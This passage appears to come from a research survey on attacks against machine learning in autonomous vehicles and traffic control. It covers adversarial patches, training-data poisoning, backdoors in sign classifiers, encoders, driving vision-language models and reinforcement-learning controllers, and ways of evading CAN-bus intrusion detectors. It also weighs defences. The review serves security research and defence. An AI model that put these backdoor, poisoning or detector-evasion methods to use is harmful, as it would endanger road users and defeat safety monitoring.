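Newer driving systems combine the pictures from several cameras into one map of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and detect vehicles and pedestrians on it. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested such detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. One detector, BEVDet,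 scored 0.22 for cars and 0.14 for pedestrians. Both scores fell to 0.00 when Xie and colleagues put a computed patch on the targets, scaled to the size of each. However, the detector was already weak without the patch, and few attackers could attach one to every pedestrian in a street.

Using the previous frame or an extra sensor gave limited protection. A version of BEVDet that also uses the previous frame scored 0.15 and 0.08 when the patches appeared only in the latest frame, but 0.00 when they appeared in every frame, as a real sticker would. A detector that combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, scored 0.20 and 0.13 under the camera attack alone. Its score fell to 0.00 only when Xie and colleagues also placed a specially shaped object on top of the targets to distort the laser readings. The patches transferred to BEVFormer, a model with a quite different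 design, and cut its score from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tests a camouflage pattern on a vehicle. The pattern lowered the detection score of one BEVFormer model from 0.618 to 0.191, and that of another multi-camera model, CVT, from 0.609 to 0.307. Further training on camouflaged examples brought BEVFormer back to 0.615, but only against the same kind of camouflage.

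An attacker may not need to touch the target vehicle. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe SABER, an attack that places objects elsewhere in the scene. Several bird's-eye-view detectors still did worse, apparently because they depend heavily on context. *AdvMTO* (2026) examines whether a detector can overlook the added object itself. It covers 919 placements of an object in 436 nuScenes scenes and uses separate placements to design and test the attack. This guards against an attack that works only in the scenes used to design it.

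LiDAR detectors are more robust when the attacker has no access to the model's internals. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a black-box attack typically reduced their performance by less than 2.6 per cent on nuScenes and on data from the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Other perturbations reduced it more. The Waymo scans are denser, with 64 laser beams against 32 in nuScenes, but this did not protect the detectors.

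### A poison that makes signs too easy to learn

Poisoning experiments alter the training images and leave the test images clean. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a method that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021 for making personal data unusable for training. Most poisoning tries to raise the model's error. This method lowers the error during training, by adding a faint pattern to each image that gives away its label. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

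minimise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over both *δ* and the model's parameters, with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

Hapuarachchi and colleagues start with correctly labelled images of signs and a ResNet18 network. They hold the network fixed and adjust the patterns added to the images to reduce its error, then hold the patterns fixed and train the network on the altered images. They repeat these steps until the network classifies 99 per cent of the altered training images correctly. All images of one kind of sign get the same pattern, because they look so alike that a network learns them easily and a separate pattern for each image would distract it less.

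A network trained on these images learns to recognise the patterns instead of the signs. It may learn that a certain faint texture means "stop" without learning to use the eight-sided shape. Real signs lack the texture, so the network fails on them. After training on clean data, the network correctly classified 99.90 per cent of clean test images from GTSRB and 98.56 per cent from CTSRD, a Chinese dataset with 58 kinds of sign. The table gives its accuracy on the same test images after the attacker had poisoned the entire training set.

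| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel value | Standard training | Training with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 4/255 | 52.10% | 99.86% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 22.38% | 99.59% |
| GTSRB | 16/255 | 10.6% | 96.05% |
| CTSRD | 4/255 | 70.26% | 98.32% |
| CTSRD | 8/255 | 45.44% | 98.32% |
| CTSRD | 16/255 | 25.18% | 98.08% |

People can barely see the smallest change, while the largest is slightly visible.

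The remedy is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. The developer randomly chooses to turn the images grey, shift their brightness and hue, or invert their colours, then trains the network on the altered images and tests it on clean ones. If the accuracy is too low, the developer adds another altered copy of the dataset and trains again. Grey images alone were enough against the two weaker attacks on GTSRB, because a grey pixel has one value instead of three, which removes much of the attack's pattern. The strongest attack required all three alterations. Adversarial training recovered somewhat less accuracy, reaching 91.52 per cent against the strongest attack.

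A more basic weakness is that the attack does little unless nearly all the training images are poisoned. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned 95 per cent of them, the network's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent, because the roughly 1,570 clean photographs left were enough for it to learn what real signs look like. The augmentation remedy also needs clean images for its accuracy checks, which used 7,842 of them on GTSRB. A developer with that many could largely defeat the attack without augmentation by adding some of them to the training set.

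Those checks would also expose the attack, since a developer would not release a sign reader that gets only one sign in ten right. The danger is greater if the developer sets aside part of the poisoned collection as a test set, because the test images would carry the same patterns and the accuracy would presumably look excellent.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues also trained a small network to tell poisoned images from clean ones, and it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They trained it on thousands of labelled examples of this particular poison, which a developer facing an unknown attack would not have.

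### BadNets and retraining

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the backdoor's victim is a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads one that is already trained. The attacker controls the whole training process and so has far more power than someone who can only add a few images to a dataset.

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 American photographs of traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They trained a separate network for each of three triggers, a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, all about the size of a Post-it note. In training, they labelled stop signs bearing the trigger as speed limits. The networks then classified as speed limits 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2 per cent of those with the bomb and 93.7 per cent of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean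 signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent respectively, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained without triggers. The bomb network might still have failed a careful acceptance test, because its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent for the network trained without triggers.

Gu and colleagues found that some groups of artificial neurons in the networks responded only to the trigger. They then took a backdoored network trained on American signs and adapted it to sort Swedish signs into five groups, retraining its last three layers on clean Swedish photographs. The earlier layers, which detect shapes and colours, did not change and still contained the trigger neurons. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. A counterpart without a backdoor classified 72.7 per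 cent of clean signs correctly, and the trigger lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 points that the adapted network lost.

The backdoor survived the retraining as a general loss of accuracy on signs with the trigger. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the strength of the connections into the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining, the loss grew to 23 percentage points, but accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3 per cent.

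Later backdoor attacks can survive defences that continue training a finished model. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tests several such defences on GTSRB. Its attack fits the trigger to each image. After one defence, 74.81 per cent of triggered signs still produced the attacker's answer when the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, and 84.12 per cent did when the share was 0.5 per cent, or about 200 photographs. After another, the figures were 52.28 and 71.29 per cent.

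### Backdoors in lane detection and newer driving models

A lane detector outputs lines, not a label, so the experimenter must decide how far a line has to move for the attack to count as a success. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) sets the shift at 60 pixels for one attack and the rotation at 9 degrees for another. The attacks poison 10 per cent of the images in two public datasets, CULane and TuSimple, with a 900-pixel trigger, equal in area to a 30-by-30 square. Pixel shift is an awkward measure of danger because 60 pixels near the horizon cover much more road than 60 pixels just ahead of the bonnet.

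Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, and some developers build them into driving systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to slow down two of these models. They took DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about driving scenes, and added a faint reflection, such as that of a bicycle or a bus, to the front-camera picture in 10 per cent of the training images. They kept the correct answer but put a long irrelevant passage, such as a funny story, before it. The training was meant to make the model produce a similarly long answer whenever such a reflection appeared, delaying the information the car needed.

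The share of triggered questions that produced the extra passage ranged from 0 to 45.79 per cent, depending on the model, the reflection and the passage. It also depended heavily on how many images were poisoned. In a further test, it was 2.87 per cent with 5 per cent of the images poisoned and 70.92 per cent with 20 per cent poisoned. In one case the average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. Liu and colleagues treat the extra words as a delay in the car's decisions, although a system that waits for even the original 177-word answer before braking is already too slow.

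*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the picture with a change of language in the text. Its measures include how often clean examples set off the planted answer, which matters because testing is more likely to reveal a backdoor that also responds to ordinary scenes.

*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a self-supervised world model, which predicts the next moments of video so that another part of the system can choose a path. The poisoned examples train the model to erase a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its predictions, so that the car does not steer round the rider. The tests poisoned 2.5 and 5 per cent of the training data. The attack succeeded on the world model in 92.5 per cent of cases and affected the chosen path in 86.2 per cent, while predictions for ordinary scenes stayed about as accurate as before.

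But a rider in blue clothes also set off the fault in 24.6 per cent of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent. Unless the clean model fails about as often, a tester with a few dozen scenes of ordinary riders would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

### Searching the training set for poison

Two well-known defences search the training data for poisoned examples using the internal numbers that a network computes for each image before it picks a label. The network labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of its trigger, but it labels a real speed-limit sign by what is printed on it, so the internal numbers for the two should differ.

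Tran, Li and Madry proposed one of these defences in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure for models of program code. The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the developer averages the network's internal numbers across all examples with that label and subtracts this average from each example's numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, then finds the direction in which the examples differ most. The developer discards the examples that lie furthest out in that direction and trains again.

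Suppose 1,000 images carry the label "speed limit" and the network describes each by two numbers. The first responds to the trigger and has a variance of 1 among clean images. The second reflects whether it was day or night and has a variance of 3. If 50 of the images are poisoned and score 10 higher on the first number, its variance rises to 5.75. The images then differ most in this direction, and the poisoned ones stand out clearly. If only five images are poisoned, the variance rises to just 1.5. The images then still differ most between day and night, so a developer who removes the outliers in that direction discards unusually dark or bright photographs and keeps the poisoned ones.

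The important measure is the share of poisoned images under one label. If an attacker poisons 200 GTSRB images and gives them all the same label, they make up only 0.5 per cent of the dataset, but about 18 per cent of the images under that label if the group is of average size.

Tran and colleagues found that their method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. Retrained networks then misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described an attack that the method mostly failed to detect. The poisoned images in that attack have plausible labels and no visible trigger, and the network's internal values for them are close to those for clean images. The method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of image classes and almost half for one pair, even though it was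 given the label to inspect and allowed to flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned.

Activation clustering, the other defence, sorts the examples under each label into two groups by the activations they produce in the model, usually with k-means. The developer then inspects any group that is suspiciously small or distinct. In the speed-limit example, this would isolate the 50 poisoned images, but with only five, k-means would separate day from night instead, because that reduces its error more. The method can also raise a false alarm when a label covers two genuine varieties of sign. Like spectral signatures, it works poorly if the poisoned images are few or resemble the clean ones, and an adaptive attacker can try to arrange either.

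Both defences require the training data. A company that downloads a finished model, like the customer in *BadNets*, usually doesn't have that data.

### From the dataset to the vehicle

Xie and colleagues had to connect their detector to a simulated car to find out what a missed detection might lead to. The car accelerated to 16 metres per second unless the detector reported an obstacle within 20 metres. When the attack hid a slower car ahead, the simulated car drove into it. They deliberately kept the driving rule simple so that the detector's errors would have a visible effect. A production car with a separate emergency-braking system might have stopped.

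Accuracy before the attack can be misleading. Hapuarachchi and colleagues used 39,209 training and test photographs in total, exactly the size of GTSRB's official training set, so all of them probably came from that set. It includes many photographs of the same physical signs, so near-duplicates may have ended up in both the training and test data. Accuracy of 99.90 per cent on this test does not mean that the network would do as well in an unfamiliar town.

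The poisoning experiments also do not show whether an attacker could reach the training data of a real car, because the researchers poisoned their own copies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use open datasets, outside data vendors or images collected from the web, and they note that developers cannot realistically inspect every example in a very large collection. Gu and colleagues add downloaded models as another route, because developers often obtained them in ways that would have let an attacker substitute a compromised one.

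Some of these attacks require much more of the attacker than others. The error-minimising poison works only if it is applied to nearly the whole dataset, so the attacker would have to supply or host the dataset. The lane-detection and reflection experiments used poison in ten per cent of the images. A firm that labels images under contract might be able to alter that many, but someone posting pictures online is unlikely to. An outsider might well manage to poison 200 photographs, but those photographs would still have to get into a collection that a carmaker or its supplier trains on.

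## Experiments on clustering, anomaly detection and self-supervised models

A traffic-sign classifier's errors are easy to count because every test photograph has a label. Operators of models that learn without labels have no such check. If a clustering model that used to sort a city's trips into five groups now produces seven, there is no list of correct groups to compare them with. If an intrusion detector stops raising alerts, the attacks may have stopped, or the detector may no longer recognise them. Researchers plant the attacks themselves, so they know what the model should have detected, but operators seldom have that information.

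Only some of the evidence comes from transport. Researchers have measured evasion of anomaly detectors using messages recorded in real cars, and one team corrupted the retraining of a different kind of detector in two real cars. The clustering attacks come from general machine learning research, and the studies of autoencoders with contaminated training data come from other fields, mainly industrial control.

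### How an autoencoder monitors a car's internal network

A car's engine, brakes and dashboard exchange messages over a shared network called the controller area network, or CAN bus. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. As Hossain and Moriano (2026) explain in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, the bus has no encryption and no way to verify a sender because it was designed on the assumption that every unit connected to it is trustworthy. An attacker who controls one unit can send a false speed under another unit's identifier. Carmakers are unlikely to replace the network soon, so researchers have put much work into detectors that monitor it for suspicious messages.

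Many of these detectors learn only from ordinary driving. *CANShield* (2022) describes one common type, the autoencoder. It consists of an encoder *φ*, which squeezes the input *x* into a few numbers, and a decoder *ψ*, which tries to rebuild the input from them. Training solves

minimise ‖*x* − *ψ*(*φ*(*x*))‖² over *φ* and *ψ*

on normal traffic. The few numbers in the middle have room only for the regularities of that traffic, so the autoencoder should rebuild an abnormal message badly. The detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

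Suppose a message contains road speed and engine speed, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the two are always equal in normal driving. The encoder can then reduce the message to one number, the average, and the decoder can write that number out twice. A true message of 0.6 and 0.6 comes back unchanged. A false message with a road speed of 0 and an engine speed of 0.6 comes back as 0.3 and 0.3, for a squared error of 0.18. If the threshold is 0.02, an attacker who can falsify only the road speed can lower it only to 0.4 without raising an alarm. An attacker who can falsify both values can report 0 and 0, which this detector rebuilds perfectly. To catch that, a detector has to compare several messages in a row, which would show that the car was travelling at 0.6 a moment earlier.

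A detector's input also determines which attacks it can catch. The autoencoder in *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) reads the identifiers of 100 consecutive messages and ignores their data. It can detect extra messages, but not a false speed sent at the right moment under the right identifier, because the sequence of identifiers stays the same. The developers set its detection threshold using attack-free recordings excluded from training.

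### Messages shaped to stay under the threshold

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six detectors that read the data. Two are autoencoders, one of which checks a single message at a time, while the other, CANdito, rebuilds 40 messages together. The other four are predictors, which forecast the next message from the previous 39 and raise an alarm if the real one differs too much.

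The experiments used over two hours of recordings from an Alfa Romeo Giulia in city and motorway traffic, with synthetic attacks added on 12 message identifiers. The assumed attacker controls a unit on the bus, silences the genuine sender and transmits in its place at the normal rate. To evade detection, the attacker computes the gradient of the anomaly score, changes the false values in the direction that lowers the score, rounds them to values the bus can carry, and repeats these steps up to 50 times.

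In one attack, the attacker gradually moves a single signal to a false value over 25 messages. The table shows the percentage of false messages that the detectors caught. In the last column, the attacker had no access to the detector and computed the changes using a surrogate predictor trained on a separate part of the recordings.

| Detector | Plain attack | Evasion with full access | Evasion through a surrogate |
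|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message autoencoder | 43 | 7 | 27 |
| CANdito | 78 | 65 | 71 |
| Four predictors | 62–63 | 12–17 | 48–49 |

CANdito was the most robust, but its result with full access probably overstates its robustness. When the attacker interleaved replayed messages with real ones, CANdito caught 42 per cent of the replayed messages. Changes computed on CANdito itself reduced this to 29 per cent at the lowest, while changes computed on a predictor trained on the same data reduced it to 21 per cent. CANdito's own gradients seem to be a poor guide to its weaknesses, and an attacker with full access could use the predictor instead.

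An attacker may not need gradients to evade detection. When Longari and colleagues replaced 25 genuine messages with 25 they had recorded earlier, the detection rate was only 36 per cent for CANdito, between 21 and 27 per cent for the predictors, and almost zero for the single-message autoencoder. Each replayed message is genuine, so only the jump at the start and end of the sequence reveals the attack.

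The detectors also raised many false alarms before anyone tried to evade them. In the test with the gradual change, only about a third of the messages that the predictors flagged were false. Attacks would be far rarer in ordinary driving than in the test, so nearly every alarm would be false. Longari and colleagues warn that adversarial training, the usual defence against evasion, could produce even more false alarms.

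However, an attacker also needs the false signal to have an effect. In several sequences that Longari and colleagues examined, the search had pushed the false signal back to nearly what the genuine unit would have sent. The attack evaded the detector but accomplished nothing, as in the example above, where the false speed could not drop below 0.4.

The search is also too slow to keep up with traffic on the bus, so Longari and colleagues computed sequences in advance and looked for moments when the preceding traffic matched. For two of the 12 identifiers, both with slowly changing signals, they found up to nearly 1,800 such moments for a single sequence, and 95 per cent of the insertions succeeded when about 38 preceding messages matched. They found few for the other ten. They left CANdito out of this test because too few sequences had evaded it completely. They also had no test car, so nobody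 knows how a vehicle would have reacted to any of these messages.

They report that changes computed on the wrong model sometimes make an attack easier to detect. For an attack that drives a signal down to zero, the predictors' detection rate does rise by 12 to 17 percentage points, but it rises just as much where the average change rounds to zero. A mismatch between the two sets of messages they compared seems a more likely cause than the changes.

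Supervised detectors can also be evaded. Hossain and Moriano trained five of them on labelled attacks, using over three and a half hours of message traffic from a real car on a rolling road. They then changed each data byte, which can range from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or 5. The detectors mostly resisted attempts to provoke false alarms, but all of them missed significantly more attacks. Hossain and Moriano computed the changes from the gradients of a neural network, but the changes also worked against detectors built from decision trees, though one of these, extra trees, resisted better than the rest. They do not claim that the altered messages would still have had their original effect on the car.

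### Corrupting what counts as normal

Researchers have studied corrupted training data much less than evasion. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports this for industrial plants and adds that existing work concentrates on detectors that keep learning after deployment, leaving open what happens when the original "normal" recordings already contain attacks.

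*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines poisoning of an autoencoder that is periodically retrained on fresh plant data. Earlier studies considered single false readings, but this attack uses sequences of them. Readings that the detector fails to flag can enter its training set and make the next version more tolerant.

A good detector can keep most poisoned data out of its training set. In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, an autoencoder limited the contamination of its own training set to just under 2 per cent. Its detection accuracy was more than 15 per cent better than that of a detector based on principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions in which data vary.

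Even 2 per cent contamination may be too much if it affects the data used to set the threshold. Suppose an operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and sets the threshold so that the ten largest errors among 1,000 supposedly normal messages exceed it. If 20 of those messages are attacks and have the largest errors, the threshold falls in the middle of them, and half of similar attack messages will pass in future. The false-alarm rate would drop to zero, which the operator might mistake for an improvement.

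The best evidence from actual cars concerns a different kind of detector, which uses voltage to check which electronic unit sent a message. Each unit produces slightly different voltages on the bus, and the detector learns these as fingerprints. Such detectors are supervised classifiers, but they too retrain in use. *Evading Voltage Based Intrusion Detection on Automotive CAN* describes an attack in which two compromised units distort the voltages recorded during retraining, so that the detector learns a false fingerprint for a third unit. One of the compromised units then imitates that fingerprint to impersonate the third. At least 90 per cent of impersonations succeeded against two detectors, in tests on real buses that included three in two cars.

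That is far stronger evidence than an experiment on recordings, because the electrical signals were real. However, the attacker must control two units at once, and fooling the detector is only a step towards moving the brakes or steering. In *CAN-LOC*, Levy, Shabtai and colleagues describe the same weakness for a single malicious device attached to the bus, which poisons the detector while the detector adapts to changes in its environment. A detector that never adapted would avoid this but would gradually stop matching the real fingerprints.

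### Attacks on clustering

Biggio and colleagues, whose attacks on clustering appear in the theory above, assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the algorithm. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019) presents an attack that does not need complete knowledge and improves its false records step by step. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the attack caused errors in four algorithms, including k-means and two that build groups by repeatedly merging smaller ones.

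*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* proves that altering one record can move others between groups, and turns this effect into an attack. The attacker alters only their own record, without knowing the algorithm. In tests, the attack found several records with this effect for every dataset and algorithm, though it assumes that a straight boundary can separate the groups.

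In clustering, one false record can change the group another record is assigned to. Suppose seven trips leave at 7:00, 8:00, 9:00, 10:48, 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, and k-means sorts them into two groups. Measured in hours, the squared error is 9.88 if the 10:48 trip joins the morning group and 11.68 if it joins the afternoon group, so k-means puts it in the morning group. If the 13:00 traveller reports 11:30 instead, the errors become 14.38 and 13.97, and the 10:48 trip moves to the afternoon group. Checking the 10:48 record would not reveal the cause, because that record has not changed.

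Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, assume an attacker who can only submit data and see the resulting groups. They attacked single algorithms and ensembles, which combine several groupings into one. The altered data also misled supervised models, including neural networks. Repeated submissions are realistic if the clustering runs as an online service. If a planning department clusters its travel data only once a year, an attacker would have to practise on a copy of the data or on something similar.

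Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, report that k-means is used extensively for data analysis and anomaly detection in systems that connect computers to physical machinery, a category in which they include vehicles. They also note that it works poorly when groups differ in size and density. Travel data probably have that problem, since commuters outnumber night-shift workers, so an analyst who saw an odd grouping could reasonably blame the method before suspecting an attacker. Comparing the groups with last year's would be of limited help, because a genuine change in how people travel would look much the same as one faked by an attacker.

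### Depth learned from video

A car with only one camera has to estimate distances from single pictures, a task known as monocular depth estimation. Laser scanners can measure the true distances for training, but a model can also learn from ordinary video, because near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones when the camera moves. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a point *Z* metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.5 / *Z* pixels. A lamp post 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels, and a house 50 metres away by 10.

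During training, one network estimates the distance of every point in a frame, and another estimates how the camera moved between that frame and a neighbouring one. The program uses both estimates to redraw one frame from the other, compares the result with the real frame, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. No true distances are supplied, so the training error measures only how well the images match. A wrong distance can leave the error unchanged if the images still match, as with a blank wall that looks the same whether it shifts by 10 pixels or 50.

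Once trained, the depth network works from a single picture, so it has no shift between images to measure and relies on appearance, which an attacker can alter with a printed patch. Cheng and colleagues designed such patches for vehicles in 2022, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes an object-oriented patch of this kind that can work in real driving. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) includes a test on a moving car with a patch on its rear. In that test, Monodepth2, a widely used model that learns without depth labels, produced a depth map with a hole where part of the car should have been.

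Later patches affect a larger area. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, let the computer choose the patch's shape and position as well as its pattern. A patch covering one-ninth of the target car caused an average depth error of 18 metres and affected over 98 per cent of the car. The danger depends on the true distance. If a car 10 metres ahead appears to be 28 metres away, a system that relies on this estimate alone may brake too late, while the same error at 100 metres leaves time for correction. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) uses patches that look like manhole covers, which would attract less attention on a road than a pattern on a car. Its evidence for a driving setting comes from simulation.

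The main defence has been adversarial training, adapted so that it still needs no measured distances. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) places a flat picture of an object in the scene, calculates how it would look from different camera positions, and trains the model to withstand attacks on that picture. In the moving-car test of 2024, a model hardened in a similar way filled the hole. The 2024 study argues that a defence that works against attacks on digital images will also work on the road, because patches generally lose strength once printed and exposed to weather and changing light. This is reasonable for the kinds of patch it tested. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its simulated camera positions do not cover all real conditions and that some attacks might escape the defence.

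Missing labels matter less for self-supervised depth models than for clustering, at least to a developer, because a few test cars with laser scanners can measure true distances and reveal a bad model before release. These tests would not reveal the effect of an adversarial patch unless someone put one in the scene.

### Faults passed on by a pretrained encoder

Self-supervised learning can also produce components for other developers. One organisation trains an image encoder on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, so that it turns any picture into a list of numbers that summarises the contents. A second organisation adds a small classifier to the finished encoder and trains only the classifier, using its own labelled pictures. It might build a traffic sign reader this way with far fewer labels than it would otherwise need.

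BadEncoder, a 2021 attack, plants a backdoor in the encoder. The attacker adjusts the encoder so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same numbers as a chosen reference picture, such as a speed-limit sign, while other pictures produce their usual numbers. The second organisation then trains its classifier on clean, correctly labelled images, so searching them for poison would find none. The classifier correctly learns to associate those numbers with speed limits. When a stop sign with the trigger appears, the encoder produces the numbers for a speed limit, and the classifier labels the sign as one. Every sign reader built on that encoder has the same fault, provided that speed limits are among its classes.

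This gives the attacker more control than in the BadNets experiment with Swedish signs, where the backdoor survived retraining only as a general loss of accuracy. In BadDreamer, the attack on a self-supervised driving model described earlier, the fault also spreads from one component to another, but the attacker has to poison the driving data. BadEncoder's attacker supplies the finished encoder and never needs to see the carmaker's data. Retraining the whole encoder on clean driving images might weaken such a backdoor, but a developer with enough data and computing power to do that thoroughly would have had less reason to use someone else's encoder.

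## Simulated attacks on reinforcement-learning control of cars and traffic signals

Researchers study attacks on reinforcement learning mainly in simulators, which recalculate the traffic after every action. Recorded data are a poor test of a controller because they do not change in response to its actions. When a signal controller gives the wrong road a green light, the queues change, and the controller's next decision depends on the new queues. Many researchers use SUMO, a program that moves each vehicle separately according to rules for following, braking and changing lanes.

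### A backdoor in a car that smooths traffic

Traffic jams can form without an accident or a bottleneck. In one experiment, drivers set off round a circular track, evenly spaced and all at the same speed. Small differences between them grew until waves of stopping and starting travelled round the track. A later experiment removed such waves by automating a single car, and other researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a simulated car to do the same.

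In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a car controlled by reinforcement learning. They used SUMO to simulate 21 vehicles on a 230-metre circular road. A neural network controlled one car's acceleration, using the speeds and positions of that car and the one ahead. Training rewarded the network for keeping all the vehicles close to a desired speed and for keeping changes in their speeds small. Trained without the backdoor, the car removed stop-and-go waves in about 50 seconds and left the traffic moving steadily at about 3.8 metres per second (14 km/h).

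Wang and colleagues assume, as in *BadNets*, that the attacker supplies the finished model. They collected 80,000 observations from the original controller, each paired with the controller's action. They then added 800 examples that each paired an observation they had selected with a harmful action, and retrained the controller on the mixture. The controller had first learned to drive by trial and error, but the retraining was closer to supervised learning, with the action as the label.

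The trigger is a combination of three values: the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. An attacker driving the car ahead can produce that combination by slowing down at the right moment, without putting a sticker on anything. Wang and colleagues allowed only combinations that are physically possible and not too unusual. They measured how unusual a combination was by its Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the values normally vary together. About 99 per cent of ordinary observations lay within a distance of 26.98, and the centre of the trigger for the congestion attack was at 15.48.

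In that attack, the attacker's car slowed to 3.64 metres per second while the automated car was 13.45 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 metres per second. The backdoored controller braked at 2.1 metres per second squared, whereas a controller without the backdoor would have accelerated gently at 0.18. Five seconds later, a second trigger made the automated car accelerate again. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds after the first trigger, and some vehicles stopped completely.

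Wang and colleagues call their other attack an insurance attack, because many countries hold the driver behind responsible for a collision. The attacker slowed to about 2.2 metres per second when the automated car was 2.17 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 metres per second. The controller without the backdoor braked hard and avoided a crash. The backdoored one accelerated and hit the attacker's car within a second, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs with different starting conditions. Judging by these speeds, the impact was at roughly 9 km/h, enough to dent a bumper and support an insurance claim but probably not to cause serious injury. The attack also worked on a two-lane ring, where the car barely accelerated and hit the attacker mainly because it failed to brake. The crash blocked one lane and started waves in the other. They demonstrated the braking-wave attack on a single lane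 only.

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the controller without a backdoor. The largest loss Wang and colleagues report is 1 per cent, so a test of ordinary performance would not expose the backdoor. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two methods described earlier for finding poisoned training data, also failed to detect it. Both methods require labels, so Wang and colleagues first labelled the examples as acceleration or braking. The spectral scores of the trigger examples fell within the range of the ordinary ones. Activation clustering should split poisoned data into two groups more cleanly than clean data, but the scores for the two splits were almost identical, at 0.75 and 0.74. This is unsurprising, because the trigger examples made up only about 1 per cent of the data and had been chosen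 to resemble ordinary ones.

That resemblance also has a drawback for the attacker, because an innocent driver might set off the backdoor. Wang and colleagues ran the controller without the trigger for 400 seconds from each of three starting times, far less driving than a fleet would do in a day. The crash trigger also resembles an obvious safety test, in which the car ahead slows sharply at short range, so a tester who tried enough speeds and gaps could find it by accident.

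### False queue reports at a junction in Cologne

In *Stop-and-Go*, the controller is compromised but its sensor readings are accurate. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) instead studies false reports sent to an uncompromised controller.

The simulation models a real junction in Cologne in SUMO, using a public benchmark's road layout and traffic demand. The junction has four approaches, each with two signal-controlled incoming lanes. The controller receives 16 numbers, which are the queue length and the waiting time of the first vehicle in the queue for each of the eight lanes. All 16 come from connected-vehicle reports, because the controller has no cameras or road detectors. Every ten seconds it picks one of eight combinations of non-conflicting green lights. If it changes the lights, the first three seconds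 are yellow.

The reward in training is the improvement since the last decision:

*r* = (*W*₀ − *W*₁)/200 + (*Q*₀ − *Q*₁)/40

*W* is the sum of the eight head-of-queue waiting times in seconds, *Q* is the total number of queuing vehicles, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the ten-second interval. If *W* falls from 300 to 200 while *Q* grows from 20 to 24, the reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Saleh and colleagues calculated rewards from the true traffic and attacked the controller only after training had ended, so the false reports could change its actions but not its policy.

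The attacker knows the queues and waiting times on one approach and can see which lights are green, but has no access to the controller's internals or to data from the other three approaches. The attacker can only add vehicles to the two reported queues on that approach, up to a fixed number per lane, so a limit of ten per lane allows 20 fake vehicles. Saleh and colleagues suggest that the attacker might control a device that reports for the whole approach, or might send messages under several false identities. They do not claim that one car with one valid identity could be counted as ten, so whether a single car is enough depends on how the city's software turns messages into queue lengths.

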